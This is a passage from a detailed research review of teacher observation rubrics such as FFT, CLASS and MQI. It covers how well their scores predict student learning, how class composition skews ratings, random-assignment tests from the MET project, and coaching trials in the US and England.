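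A full point is a large difference, since half of the teachers scored between 2.94 and 3.53. Kane and colleagues therefore also compared teachers rated in the top quartile with those rated in the bottom quartile. A student who started at the 50th percentile would finish 3.28 percentile points higher in reading and 2.45 points higher in mathematics with a top-quartile teacher than with a bottom-quartile one. When they instead ranked teachers by their total effect on test scores, the differences were 6.96 points in reading and 6.43 in mathematics. They concluded that the observed practices accounted for just under half of the measurable differences between teachers.

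Dividing the gaps gives ratios of 0.47 for reading and 0.38 for mathematics, comparable to MET's correlations with underlying value-added. Squaring these ratios shows that the ratings account for only about 22 per cent of the variation in reading and 15 per cent in mathematics.

The Cincinnati percentile gaps also aren't directly comparable with MET's. They correspond to the difference between a teacher at the 75th percentile and one at the 25th, who are 1.35 SDs apart on a bell curve. MET compared the averages of the top and bottom quarters, which are 2.54 SDs apart. Calculated MET's way, the Cincinnati gaps would be about 0.15 SD in reading and 0.12 SD in mathematics.

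Even after allowing for this, Cincinnati's ratings predicted gains better than MET's FFT scores did, especially in reading. The reading test may partly explain the difference, since MET's results in English depended heavily on which test students took. The number of lessons can't explain it, because MET's comparison with the previous year also used four lessons.

Burgess, Rawal and Taylor (2022), in *Characterising Effective Teaching*, studied 32 secondary schools in England. Teachers with little training in observation rated colleagues at their own school on a 12-point version of the FFT scale. The researchers compared the ratings with students' results in the GCSEs, the national exams they take at about 16. After adjusting for earlier test scores and other differences, they found that students scored 0.06 SD higher with a teacher rated one SD higher.

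The SD of teachers' total effects on GCSE results is about 0.27, so the rating captured roughly 0.06 ÷ 0.27, or 0.22, of it. This is close to the correlation of 0.19 that MET found for FFT in mathematics. Teachers' ratings in England go with larger differences in exam results than MET's do, mainly because teachers have a larger effect on GCSE scores. That larger effect is partly because students often have the same teacher for two years.

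The benefit was greatest for students with lower earlier results. For a student whose earlier results were one SD above average, it was about 0.03 SD instead of 0.06. Burgess and colleagues also warned that teachers may already know which of their fellow teachers get good results and rate them accordingly. The ratings would then predict exam scores even if observing the lesson added no information.

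So a detailed rubric may predict no better than a general impression. Kane and colleagues reported that informal ratings by principals and mentor teachers had predicted gains about as well as Cincinnati's system. Burgess and colleagues read the research differently and described school leaders' subjective ratings as less consistent predictors. Kane and colleagues defended the detailed rubric by arguing that it gives teachers specific advice, which an overall opinion does not.

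### Which practices predict gains best

Specific advice is useful only if the rubric can identify which practices matter. In *The content, predictive power, and potential bias in five widely used teacher observation instruments* (2016), Gill, Shoji and colleagues reanalysed the MET data to test this. They sorted the items of the five rubrics into common dimensions, averaged the scores within each, and compared the averages with underlying value-added.

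| Dimension of teaching | Correlation with underlying value-added |
|---|---|
| Classroom management | 0.28 |
| Students' intellectual engagement | 0.22 |
| Feedback and assessment | 0.20 |
| Supportive learning environment | 0.18 |
| Lesson structure | 0.18 |
| Language and discussion | 0.14 |
| Understanding of content | 0.13 |

Classroom management, which includes keeping order and not wasting time, had the highest correlation with student gains. This doesn't necessarily mean it matters most for learning, because raters also score it more reliably, which raises the correlation. For a single lesson scored with FFT, reliability was 0.33 for managing behaviour and 0.15 for questioning. If both practices were equally important, this difference alone would make the correlation for managing behaviour about 1.5 times as large (√(0.33 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 1.48). In the table, classroom management's correlation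 is twice that of language and discussion, so reliability could explain much of the lead but probably not all of it.

Studies that used FFT or a rubric derived from it differ on which practices matter in which subject. In Cincinnati, among teachers with the same overall score, the students of those relatively better at classroom management gained more in mathematics, and the students of those relatively better at questioning and discussion gained more in reading, though the reading result was not statistically significant. Burgess and colleagues found nearly the reverse in England. Ratings of instruction, which include questioning, predicted mathematics results, and ratings of the classroom environment, which include managing behaviour, predicted English results.

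Such conflicts may arise partly because observers don't separate the practices very well. In the English schools, the average correlation between a teacher's ratings on two FFT components was 0.70. A teacher whom colleagues rated highly on one component usually got high ratings on the rest, so researchers can learn little about what each practice contributes.

Burgess and colleagues also asked observers to record how much of the lesson was spent on each of 12 activities, without judging how well the teacher did them. In mathematics, an extra SD of time on practice and assessment was associated with exam scores 0.07 SD higher. In English, an extra SD of time on group work and open discussion was associated with scores 0.05 SD higher. These results hardly changed when the researchers accounted for the quality ratings. A record of class activities therefore predicted exam results about as well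 as a judgement of how well the teacher taught, though changing the activities might not raise scores.

### Weak links in preschools

CLASS is also widely used with younger children. By 2016, ten US states included it in their systems for checking preschool quality, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of a Measure of Staff/Child Interaction Quality* (Perlman, Falenchuk and colleagues, 2016). Officials use the results in important funding decisions, and some systems publish the ratings for parents.

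The evidence that CLASS predicts how much children learn is even weaker for preschool than for older grades. Guerrero Rosada, Weiland and colleagues (2020), in *Null relations between CLASS scores and gains in children's language, math*, followed 307 children in 42 Boston preschool classrooms. None of the CLASS domains predicted gains in vocabulary or executive function, the skills children use to control their attention and behaviour. An earlier study of Boston preschools found much the same. In New America's *Q&A About Measuring Quality in Pre-K Classrooms*, the researchers added that CLASS did not predict gains in mathematics either.

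With only 42 classrooms, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.15 in either direction, so the study could easily miss a relationship as weak as those in MET. But a larger body of evidence also suggests that any link is weak. *Beyond the Null Effect* (Lee and Hooper, 2026) reviews several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and reports that correlations between classroom quality and preschool children's gains are generally below 0.15.

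If quality matters only above a certain level, a straight-line correlation would understate its importance. Harding, Nguyen and Aikens (2025), in *Do Early Childhood Environment Rating Scale-3 and Pre-K Classroom Assessment Scoring System*, tested for such a threshold with CLASS and a second preschool rubric. Only 3 of their 30 threshold results were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two at the usual 5 per cent level. The Boston researchers looked for a link among higher-quality classrooms and found none.

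Lee and Hooper argue instead that poor measurement hides a real relationship. They reanalysed 2018 data from Early Head Start, a US programme for infants and toddlers from low-income families. They used a model that separated differences between classrooms from errors in individual items and from differences between childcare centres, which can affect both ratings and children's progress. In this model, classroom differences accounted for nearly half of the variation in each item. With these adjustments, support for thinking and language predicted children's English communication skills, and emotional support predicted their social and emotional skills.

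An earlier analysis of the same data had found almost no links, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model. Item errors alone can't explain weak correlations. Lee and Hooper cite studies in which accounting for these errors made associations 15 to 30 per cent stronger, which would raise a correlation from 0.10 to at most 0.13. Their argument therefore relies on the other adjustments, especially those for differences between centres and between teachers. Researchers will need to repeat the analysis on other data to see whether it finds the same links.

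CLASS may also miss the things that matter most to young children. In *Research strengthens the case for better measurement in early childhood education* (2021), Guerrero Rosada told the Early Learning Network that quality can vary between children in the same classroom. A rater who gives the room one score cannot record that a teacher talks often with one child and rarely with another. The researchers suggested measuring more specific practices, the content of lessons and each child's own experience.

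There is some evidence that other rubrics can predict student gains better. *Dimensionality and Predictive validity of the Classroom Learning Activities Checklist in Prekindergarten* (Reynolds and Candee, 2019) examines a short checklist of how far a classroom encourages children to work on tasks and direct their own learning. Across 72 classrooms in one preschool programme, higher scores went with larger gains in literacy, with an effect size of 0.34 SD. CLASS has also predicted kindergarten children's test scores in Ecuador, where Burgess and colleagues cite estimates of 0.05 to 0.07 SD.

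### Whether test gains are the right yardstick

A weak correlation between two measures doesn't show which one is flawed. Guarino and Stacy objected that the MET project judged rubrics against value-added, when neither fully measures good teaching. For example, a teacher who is good at managing behaviour may not raise test scores much but may teach children habits that help them later in life. Observers might notice this even though a test can't measure it.

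The MET data allow a partial test of this objection because the researchers collected other outcomes. Students took either a second mathematics test designed to measure conceptual understanding or a second reading test that required short written answers instead of multiple choice. They also reported how hard they worked and whether the class was a happy place to be. The researchers adjusted all these outcomes for students' earlier test scores and backgrounds, as they did for value-added.

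The next table shows the gap between the top and bottom quarters of teachers for each outcome, measured in a different class from the one used to rank them. The gaps are in SDs of student scores or survey answers.

| Subject and ranking | State test | Second test | Effort | Attachment to class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: CLASS | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Mathematics: FFT | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
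| Mathematics: UTOP | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Mathematics: MQI | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics: past gains | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| English: CLASS | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| English: FFT | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| English: PLATO | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| English: past gains | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The objection is strongest in English. FFT scores barely predicted gains on the state test, with a gap of 0.02 SD, but the gap on the written reading test was 0.14 SD. All three rubrics predicted results on the written test at least as well as past gains on the state test did. The MET researchers suggested that the weak link with state test gains was due to the tests themselves. Most consisted of multiple-choice questions about short passages, whereas teachers beyond the early grades also teach writing.

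In mathematics, past gains predict clearly better than the rubrics only on the state test, which is also the test used to calculate them. Their gap falls from 0.24 SD on that test to 0.11 SD on the conceptual test, the same as UTOP's and only slightly above the 0.08 SD for FFT and MQI. Part of their predictive power is therefore specific to the state test. The project published no standard errors for these gaps, which Guarino and Stacy criticised, so small differences between the rubrics may be due to chance.

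The survey results also partly support the objection. In English, teachers with high CLASS or FFT scores had students who felt more attached to the class, and the gap was twice as large as the one for past gains. MQI and PLATO, which focus on how teachers handle the subject, hardly predicted attachment. A school that cares about whether students enjoy lessons would therefore learn more from a rubric that covers classroom atmosphere.

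The rubrics look more useful when judged by these broader outcomes than by state tests alone, but the relationship is still not strong. The largest gap for any rubric on any outcome was 0.20 SD. The student survey produced gaps of more than 0.50 SD in attachment, but it had an advantage because the attachment questions came from the same survey. These results don't test Guarino and Stacy's suggestion about benefits later in life, because the MET researchers measured the outcomes only while the students were still in the teachers' classes.

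## Ruling out that the students, not the teaching, drive the score

A class of attentive, hard-working students can raise both a teacher's ratings and her value-added score, even if she teaches no better than her colleagues. Comparing one year's ratings with another year's gains doesn't remove this advantage if the principal assigns her such students every year.

In *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?*, Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013) found that, before the MET project assigned any classes at random, some teachers consistently got the highest- or lowest-scoring students in their school. Among teachers in the same school, these lasting differences in students' earlier scores had an SD of about 0.30, in units of the SD of student scores. Researchers can adjust for earlier scores, but a school that sorts on test results may also sort on behaviour or parental support.

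### How far ratings move with the class

Districts usually adjust value-added scores for the students in the class, but not observation scores. In the four urban districts that Brookings studied, only 22 per cent of teachers had test gains in their evaluations, while observations counted for at least 40 per cent of every teacher's score. For teachers in grades and subjects without state tests, observations counted for 50 to 75 per cent, according to *Getting Classroom Observations Right* (Whitehurst, Chingos and Lindquist, 2015). None of the districts had a way to correct observation scores when one teacher had a more able class than another.

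Uncorrected ratings differ greatly between teachers of low-achieving and high-achieving students. *Classroom Composition Affects Teacher Performance Ratings* (Delgado and Sartain, 2026) cites the Brookings finding that teachers of high-achieving students were nearly four times as likely to be rated in the top fifth as teachers of low-achieving students. In the paper's own Chicago data, 40 per cent of teachers whose classes were in the bottom quarter for earlier test scores were also rated in the bottom quarter, and only 11 per cent were rated in the top quarter.

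These gaps don't show how much the students affect the ratings, because better teachers may get stronger classes. The MET project's random assignment of classes in 2010–11 removes most of that problem within a school. *Classroom Context and Measured Teacher Performance* (Steinberg and Garrett, 2015) used that assignment to study FFT scores. According to a summary from the University of Pennsylvania's education school, *Study calls into Question the Effectiveness and Fairness of Many High-Stakes Teacher Evaluations*, mathematics teachers were six times more likely to be among the top performers when they had the highest-achieving students, and English teachers were twice as likely. Among teachers with the lowest-achieving students, 18 per cent in mathematics and 37 per cent in English received high ratings. "Top performers" must be a narrower group than teachers with high ratings, since six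 times 18 per cent is more than 100 per cent.

It is unclear which subject is more sensitive. The ratios suggest mathematics, but Gill and colleagues' report for the Institute of Education Sciences found that English scores may be more susceptible. According to Steinberg and Garrett, cited in Education Week (2016), this may be because mathematics teaching tends to be more direct and depends less on group work and conversation.

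Students affect some rubric ratings more than others. eSchool News (2016) reports that teachers with higher-achieving students got higher ratings for communicating with students and engaging them in learning, while ratings for questioning and for using assessment were largely unrelated to achievement. The questioning result is surprising because FFT's top level requires students to ask demanding questions. Questioning is one of the least reliable components, though, so noise may be hiding a relationship.

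Campbell and Ronfeldt (2016), in *Observational Evaluation of Teachers*, raised the same concern. Their later analysis of the MET experiment also found higher ratings for teachers with higher-achieving classes. They thought raters might be biased and teachers might really teach better with such classes, but they couldn't separate the two explanations.

Unlike the MET ratings, the scores that Delgado and Sartain studied have consequences for teachers. Chicago's principals and assistant principals use a version of FFT, and their observations make up 70 per cent of a teacher's evaluation. The data cover 10,934 teachers over five school years. The researchers combined students' earlier test scores, grades, attendance, suspensions and repeated years into an index of how easy a class should be to teach. They then assumed that a score has three parts:

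observation score = teacher's quality + δ × class index + noise

When different teachers are compared, δ also includes any tendency for better teachers to get easier classes. The researchers therefore compared each teacher with herself in other years at the same school, which cancels out her lasting quality. A class one SD higher on the index raised her score by 0.07 SD, compared with 0.17 SD when they compared different teachers. More than half of the 0.17 SD may therefore reflect which teachers get the easier classes, or other lasting differences between teachers and schools.

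An effect of 0.07 SD is small for one teacher in one year. A teacher's classes vary from year to year only about 0.4 times as much as classes vary across the city, so a typical change would move her score by less than 0.03 SD. The effect matters more for teachers who always get difficult classes. If two equally good teachers had classes two SDs apart on the index every year, their scores would always differ by 0.14 SD.

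The main threat to this result is that principals might reward improving teachers by giving them easier classes. Delgado and Sartain controlled for experience and found similar effects among teachers with at least five years in the job. A teacher's current class also didn't predict her past or future ratings, which it probably would have if principals were rewarding improvement.

Easier classes also raised scores for planning and professional responsibilities, by 0.05 SD each, although much of that work happens when no students are present. A principal who sees a good lesson may think better of everything else the teacher does, or an easier class may leave the teacher more time to plan. In either case, the teacher's score would change if she had different students.

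### Testing the predictions with randomly assigned classes

Ratings can depend partly on the students and still identify teachers who cause more learning. The MET project's second year tested whether they do. Principals drew up class lists for groups of teachers who taught the same subject to the same grade, and analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, matched the lists to teachers at random. The main sample had 1,181 teachers in grades 4 to 8. Kane and colleagues had already predicted each teacher's effect on test scores by combining the previous year's value-added, FFT scores and student survey results with the teacher's experience and degrees.

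Many students changed classes after the random assignment. The share who stayed with their assigned teacher all year ranged from 27 per cent in Memphis to 66 per cent in Dallas. Comparing students by the teacher they ended up with would have reintroduced the sorting, so the researchers used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on differences created by the random assignment.

1. They measured how much more students learned when their assigned teacher had a higher prediction, whether or not they stayed with that teacher.
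2. They measured how much of the difference in predictions remained between the teachers the students actually had. On average, 29 per cent did.
3. They divided the first result by the second.

For example, suppose the teachers assigned to two classes have predicted effects 0.10 SD apart. After some students move, the teachers they actually have differ by only 0.029 SD in average predicted effect. If the class assigned the teacher with the higher predicted effect finishes 0.028 SD ahead, the ratio is 0.028 ÷ 0.029, or 0.97. A ratio of 1 means the predicted differences were the right size on average, while 0 means they were unrelated to the teachers' actual effects.

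| Prediction based on | Ratio | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All measures combined | 0.96 | 0.71 to 1.20 |
| Past gains | 1.15 | 0.86 to 1.44 |
| FFT observations | 0.81 | 0.23 to 1.38 |
| Student survey | 0.94 | 0.33 to 1.55 |

The combined measure predicted well, but most of its predictive power came from past gains, not observations. With past gains and the survey included, FFT observation scores made a statistically significant contribution only in middle-school English.

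The observation-only test gives more direct support. Its interval excludes zero, which suggests that teachers predicted to do better caused more learning. But the ratio only shows whether the predictions were the right size, and the predictions were small. A full point on FFT's four-point scale predicted between 0.05 and 0.11 SD more achievement, depending on the subject and grade level, and teachers in the same school rarely differ by a full point. The predictions also used teachers' experience and degrees, which may explain some of the result.

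The experiment compared teachers only with colleagues in the same school, because the researchers couldn't move students or teachers between schools. Its results therefore can't support ranking teachers across a district, though many districts use the scores that way.

Garrett and Steinberg (2015) used the same experiment to test FFT without the other measures. According to the Fordham Institute, the sample included 1,559 teachers, and the analysis based on random assignment estimated that students of a "proficient" teacher would gain 1.2 to 1.5 months more in mathematics than students of a "basic" one, but no more in English. When the researchers used the classes students actually ended up in, the advantage was 3.4 months in mathematics and 3.6 in reading. They thought the true effect was somewhere in between, because students had moved between classes in ways that weren't random. *Teacher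 Effectiveness and Classroom Composition* (Aucejo, Coate and colleagues, 2018) reports that FFT had no clear effect in the versions of Garrett and Steinberg's analysis that relied on the assigned teacher.

Student movement could explain most of the gap in mathematics. If the lower figure compares students by assigned teacher, it understates the effect, because Kane and colleagues found that only 28 per cent of the difference between assigned teachers reached students in mathematics. A true advantage of 3.4 months would then appear as about one month, close to what Garrett and Steinberg found. Movement doesn't explain the English result as well. There, 33 per cent of the difference reached students, so an advantage of 3.6 months should have appeared as 1.2 months, but none appeared. The experiment is compatible with a modest effect in mathematics but gives little support for one in English.

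### Predicting later ratings is not predicting learning

Bacher-Hicks, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *An Evaluation of Bias in Three Measures of Teacher Quality*, ran a smaller experiment with fewer students changing classes. They used data from the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness (NCTE), which followed fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics teachers in four US east coast districts for three years. In the third year, they randomly assigned classes to 66 teachers, and 71 per cent of the students stayed with their assigned teacher all year.

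Raters scored videos of lessons on MQI and CLASS. The researchers predicted each teacher's third-year rubric score from earlier measures and compared the prediction with the score she received with her randomly assigned class. For MQI, each predicted difference of one point corresponded to an actual difference of 0.93 points (standard error 0.28), which is close to 1 and clearly different from 0. For CLASS, the figure was 0.88, but its standard error of 0.54 was too large to rule out either 0 or 1. The CLASS test was weak because the randomly assigned teachers differed little in their lasting CLASS scores.

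The MQI result means that a teacher's predicted score depends little on unmeasured qualities of the students she usually teaches. The outcome in this test was another MQI score, so the result doesn't show that students of high-scoring teachers learn more. A rubric that gave points for wearing a tie could pass the same test, because teachers would probably dress the same way for a new class.

The result also doesn't contradict the findings from Chicago, where principals use unadjusted scores. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues adjusted the rubric scores for the class's earlier test scores and other characteristics before making their predictions, and combined MQI with four other measures. Their test therefore supports using adjusted scores as part of a combined prediction.

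The experiment strengthens the case for using value-added as a yardstick. When the researchers pooled their mathematics results with those of MET and an earlier experiment in Los Angeles, teachers' predicted effects on test scores matched their actual effects, with a ratio of 0.95 (standard error 0.10).

A study of kindergartens in Ecuador (Araujo and others, 2016) connects a rubric to learning more directly. The schools assigned children to teachers almost at random, so teachers with high CLASS scores did not, on average, start with stronger students than their colleagues. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues report that differences in the observation scores predicted differences in the children's gains. Burgess and colleagues cite estimates that children gained 0.05 to 0.07 SD more with a teacher who scored one SD higher on CLASS.

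In MET, the correlation between CLASS and underlying value-added in mathematics was 0.24, and the SD of teachers' effects was about 0.14. Multiplying the two gives about 0.03 SD of achievement for each SD of CLASS. The effect in Ecuador was about twice as large, although the children were younger and took different tests. The Ecuador result shows that CLASS can still be linked to learning when schools don't choose which students each teacher gets. But random assignment of students can't separate the effect of the practices CLASS measures from the effect of the same teachers' other strengths.

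### When a practice suits one class better than another

The tests so far rest on the assumption that a good practice helps every class equally. Aucejo and colleagues used the MET experiment to check this for mathematics in grades 4 and 5, with 147 teachers and 2,632 students. They divided the FFT practices into two groups. One was classroom management. The other, which they called challenge and student-centred practices, included questioning, discussion and demanding work.

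On average, neither group had a statistically significant effect on mathematics scores. But the effect of classroom management depended on how well the class had done the year before. With class achievement measured in SDs from the average class, the estimates were:

effect of one SD better management = 0.008 + 0.074 × class's prior achievement

In a class one SD above average, better management would raise scores by about 0.08 SD. In an average class it would do almost nothing, and in a class one SD below average the formula gives −0.07 SD. The negative figure assumes a straight-line relationship, so it is weak evidence that good management harms weaker classes. The estimates do suggest that a practice can help some classes even when its average effect is near zero.

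Questioning and discussion worked less well in classes where students' earlier scores varied more. The estimated effect was 0.05 SD lower in a class one SD more varied than average. A discussion may be harder to run when some students already understand the topic and others lack the basics. Aucejo and colleagues found these patterns even after controlling for teachers' subject knowledge, student surveys and principals' opinions, but their study of 147 teachers was too small to measure the size of the patterns precisely.

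Even a perfectly accurate record of a teacher's practices may not show how much her next class will learn. Aucejo and colleagues simulated moving teachers among similar classes in their own schools and recalculated how much each teacher contributed to learning. More than three-quarters of the teachers who had ranked near the bottom no longer did. The simulation treats uncertain estimates as exact, so the true figure could be much lower.

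Schools might be able to use these differences to place teachers where they are most effective. Graham, Ridder and colleagues (2020), in *Teacher-to-classroom assignment and student achievement*, estimated the benefit using FFT scores and students' earlier test results. They estimate that the best assignment within districts would raise average achievement by 0.02 SD over random assignment, while replacing the least effective 5 per cent of teachers with average ones would add about 0.015 SD. They describe their results as provisional. Reassignment requires no new staff, but some teachers' contracts give them a say in where they work, and a district might have to pay others to move.

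### Adjusting scores or randomizing classes

A district can correct observation scores for differences between students, much as value-added models adjust test scores. It estimates how observation scores vary with students' earlier achievement, attendance and behaviour, then subtracts the difference expected for each teacher's class. This mainly requires good student records, plus some statistical work. Small districts have too few teachers for reliable estimates, so Brookings recommends that states calculate the adjustment weights for them.

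Brookings found that adjusting for student demographics made observation scores nearly independent of students' incoming achievement. Independence isn't necessarily the right goal, though. If a school gives its best teachers the strongest classes, fair scores will correlate with incoming achievement, and removing all of that correlation would penalise those teachers.

The MET experiment gives some evidence that adjusting for the average characteristics of a class removes some real differences between teachers in the same school. Kane and colleagues examined the part of teachers' predicted effects that this adjustment removes. After random assignment, that part still predicted how much students learned. The researchers couldn't test whether the same is true between schools, where the adjustment may be more necessary.

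Using the within-teacher estimate would reduce this problem. In Chicago, a teacher whose class was one SD above average on the index would lose 0.07 SD from her score under that estimate, but 0.17 SD under the between-teacher estimate. The within-teacher estimate requires several years of data on the same teachers.

Adjusting scores changes few individual rankings but can shift the average rank of particular groups. In the MET data, adjusted and unadjusted FFT scores correlated at 0.95. Delgado and Sartain estimate that adjusting scores in Chicago would raise Black teachers' average rank by about 8 percentile points relative to other teachers.

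Steinberg suggested to Education Week that districts average scores over several years. Averaging is simple and evens out the effect of an unusually good or bad class, but it doesn't help a teacher who gets difficult classes every year.

Random assignment deals with unmeasured differences that adjustment cannot remove, but it is much harder to arrange. Every teacher in a group must be able to take any of the classes, which excludes many who specialise in special education or in teaching students who are learning English. In Denver, some groups mixed teachers who were certified to teach Spanish-speaking students with others who were not, and the random assignments largely broke down. Of the 316 teachers who took part in the NCTE study in at least one of its three years, only 132 were teaching in participating schools in the third year, and 66 took part in the experiment.

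Kane and colleagues consider it unrealistic to run such an experiment every year or for every new measure. It is more practical to adjust scores routinely and occasionally use random assignment to test whether the adjusted scores still predict learning. They recommend repeating the test once scores have consequences for teachers, because that pressure could make the measures less accurate.

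## Testing whether better-rated teaching causes more learning

Random assignment can show that students learn more with a highly rated teacher, but not which part of her teaching helps them. If they learn more because she knows mathematics well, her skilful questioning may predict their learning without adding to it.

A predictor like this is enough to identify which teachers need help. But a district that wants to raise achievement by training teachers in questioning needs to know whether improving their questioning makes students learn more. To test whether a practice has this effect, researchers give some teachers coaching or feedback on it, preferably choosing them at random, and compare their rubric scores and their students' results with those of other teachers. They need both measures because coaching can raise achievement in ways unrelated to the rubric.

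### How much a better score should be worth

The MET correlations give a rough idea of what to expect from such a trial. In mathematics, FFT scores correlated at 0.19 with underlying value-added, and the SD of teachers' effects was about 0.137. Students of a teacher one SD higher on FFT therefore gained about 0.026 SD more.

That figure understates what a real improvement would be worth, because much of the difference between two teachers' scores is noise. The noise mostly averages out when researchers measure how far a programme raises the scores of many teachers. The conversion therefore has to divide by the reliability of the scores, which was 0.40 in the comparison between two classes:

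expected gain per SD of FFT score = 0.19 × 0.137 ÷ 0.40 = 0.065 SD

The same calculation gives about 0.08 SD for CLASS and, very roughly, 0.11 SD for MQI. These benchmarks assume that the practices in the rubric cause the whole correlation. If the practices only help identify good teachers and don't themselves cause learning, the expected gain is zero.

By this estimate, a programme that raised FFT scores by half an SD would raise test scores by about 0.03 SD, which hardly any trial could detect. *Teacher Observation* (Worth, Sizmur and colleagues, 2017) evaluated a programme in 82 English secondary schools, enough to detect an effect of 0.11 SD. Because the smallest detectable effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of schools, detecting 0.03 SD would take about 13 times as many, or roughly 1,100 schools. A trial that finds no gain in learning is therefore often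 weak evidence against the scored practices. A gain well above 0.1 SD is also hard to attribute to those practices alone.

### Trials in which students learned more

My Teaching Partner–Secondary is a coaching programme built around CLASS. In *An Interaction-Based Approach to Enhancing Secondary School Instruction and Student Achievement* (2011), Allen, Pianta and colleagues randomly assigned 78 teachers in 12 schools to the programme or their usual training. Each coached teacher sent in a lesson video about twice a month. The coach chose short clips that showed a strength or weakness on one CLASS dimension and asked the teacher to look at how the students had reacted. The two then planned changes in a 20- to 30-minute phone call.

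During the coaching year, the coached teachers' students did not do better by a statistically significant margin. The following year, after the coaching had ended, these teachers' new students scored 0.22 SD higher on Virginia's state tests than the comparison classes. The researchers had expected a delay because most of the first year's lessons took place before the teachers had changed much.

Coached teachers also had better CLASS scores at the end of the coaching year, and Allen and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether this explained the later gain. The analysis multiplies the effect of coaching on CLASS scores by the relationship between CLASS scores and later achievement. Random assignment supports only the first estimate. The second compares teachers who ended up with different scores, and a conscientious teacher might both improve her CLASS score and prepare better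 lessons, which could themselves raise achievement. The results were consistent with the idea that improving the teaching CLASS measures raises achievement, but the researchers acknowledged that this kind of analysis can't confirm it.

The gain is also surprisingly large. An effect of 0.22 SD is 1.6 times the SD of teachers' effects in MET mathematics, enough to lift an average teacher to about the 95th percentile. Even if coaching had raised CLASS scores by 1 SD, the benchmark would predict a gain of only 0.08 SD. Either coaching improved aspects of teaching that CLASS doesn't measure, or the trial overestimated the effect of coaching. A third of the teachers dropped out after random assignment, and those who stayed chose which of their classes the researchers would test. Pianta co-wrote the version of CLASS used in the trial and part-owned the company that distributes the preschool version.

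A second trial lost fewer teachers, with 86 of the 97 selected staying to the end. In *Enhancing Secondary School Instruction and Student Achievement*, Allen, Hafen and colleagues (2015) spread lighter coaching over two years in five urban schools. In the second year, coached teachers' students scored 0.31 SD higher, or 0.48 SD after adjusting for earlier scores and background. The researchers equated the adjusted effect with a rise from the 50th to the 59th percentile, but on a bell curve a 0.48 SD rise would reach the 68th.

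In its 2017 review, the What Works Clearinghouse classed the trial as a quasi-experiment that met its standards "with reservations". The trial strengthens the case for the coaching but adds little evidence on whether raising CLASS scores increases learning, because the researchers reported no CLASS scores.

Evidence from Cincinnati links changes in ratings to changes in learning more directly. Taylor and Tyler (2012), in *The Effect of Evaluation on Teacher Performance*, studied 105 mid-career mathematics teachers going through the district's full evaluation for the first time. Observers gave each teacher written feedback on the lessons they scored. Because the district scheduled evaluations mainly by hiring year, the researchers could compare students the same teacher taught before, during and after her evaluation, with little risk that she had picked a convenient year.

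Students scored 0.11 SD higher in mathematics after their teacher's evaluation than similar students had before it. Using the scheduled evaluation year instead of the actual one reduced the estimated gain to 0.07 SD. Reading scores did not improve.

Taylor and Tyler then divided the teachers into quarters by how much their ratings rose between the first and last observations.

| Rise in ratings during the evaluation year | Later gain in students' mathematics scores |
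|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 0.05 SD |
| Second quarter | 0.04 SD |
| Third quarter | 0.17 SD |
| Largest quarter | 0.20 SD |

We would see this pattern if better-rated teaching caused more learning, but a difference between teachers who take feedback seriously and teachers who don't could also produce it. The difference between the top and bottom quarters could also be due to chance, because it is about 0.15 SD and each of the two estimates has a standard error of more than 0.07 SD. The researchers couldn't tell what the teachers had changed. Being observed and talking about their work may have led teachers to fix weaknesses that the rubric doesn't cover.

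*Learning Job Skills from Colleagues at Work* (Papay, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested a way to improve particular rubric skills. Tennessee's public schools score every teacher from 1 to 5 on 19 skills, using a rubric that draws partly on Danielson's work. In 14 schools, the researchers picked low-scoring teachers and matched each with a colleague who was strong where the teacher was weak. For example, a teacher with a 2 for questioning might get a partner with a 4. The researchers then randomly chose seven of the schools and sent the lists of pairs only to those principals. This let them compare the low-scoring teachers in those schools with the ones they had matched in the other seven, who were not offered a partner.

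Students of the weak teachers scored 0.12 SD higher in the schools that received the lists. The gain was 0.19 SD when the partner was strong in an above-average share of the teacher's weak skills, and 0.04 SD, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the share was lower. The partner's overall value-added made no clear difference. Weak teachers' ratings rose by 0.27 SD in the weak skills where their partners were strong, but by much less, if at all, in their other weak skills.

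This is better evidence that improving the rated skills causes more learning than a rise in both measures alone would be, because the benefit depended on which skills the partner could teach. But the ratings came from school leaders who knew about the experiment. Principals also had a spreadsheet showing which skills each pair matched on, so they may have looked for improvement in those skills.

The rise in ratings also looks too small to explain the 0.12 SD gain in achievement. Averaged over all 19 skills, weak teachers' ratings rose by only 0.05 SD, which on the FFT benchmark would correspond to about 0.003 SD of achievement. Even a rise of 0.27 SD in every skill would correspond to only about 0.02 SD. The teachers may have improved in ways their principals' ratings didn't capture. The 0.12 SD estimate may also be too high, since it comes from only 14 schools.

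### Two analyses of one English trial

*Teacher peer observation and student test scores* (Burgess, Rawal and Taylor, 2020) tested whether teachers in England improve by watching and scoring one another. The study randomly assigned 41 of 82 secondary schools with many poor students to a programme of peer observation. English and mathematics teachers visited colleagues' lessons for 15 to 20 minutes and scored them on ten FFT components. No pay or formal consequences depended on the scores. Students in the assigned schools scored 0.073 SD higher on their GCSEs than students in the other schools.

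Worth and colleagues, the trial's independent evaluators, found no effect. Their estimate was −0.01 SD, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.06.

The two teams counted different students. Worth and colleagues based their main result on students who took their exams in 2016, after two years of the programme. Burgess and colleagues also included students who took them in 2015, after less than one year. Their appendix reports an effect of 0.106 SD for the 2015 group but only 0.037 SD for the 2016 group. The 2016 estimate is not significantly different from zero and lies inside Worth and colleagues' interval. The positive result therefore comes mainly from students with less exposure to the programme. Chance could explain the difference between the groups, but if teachers were steadily building up their skills, one would expect a larger effect in the 2016 group.

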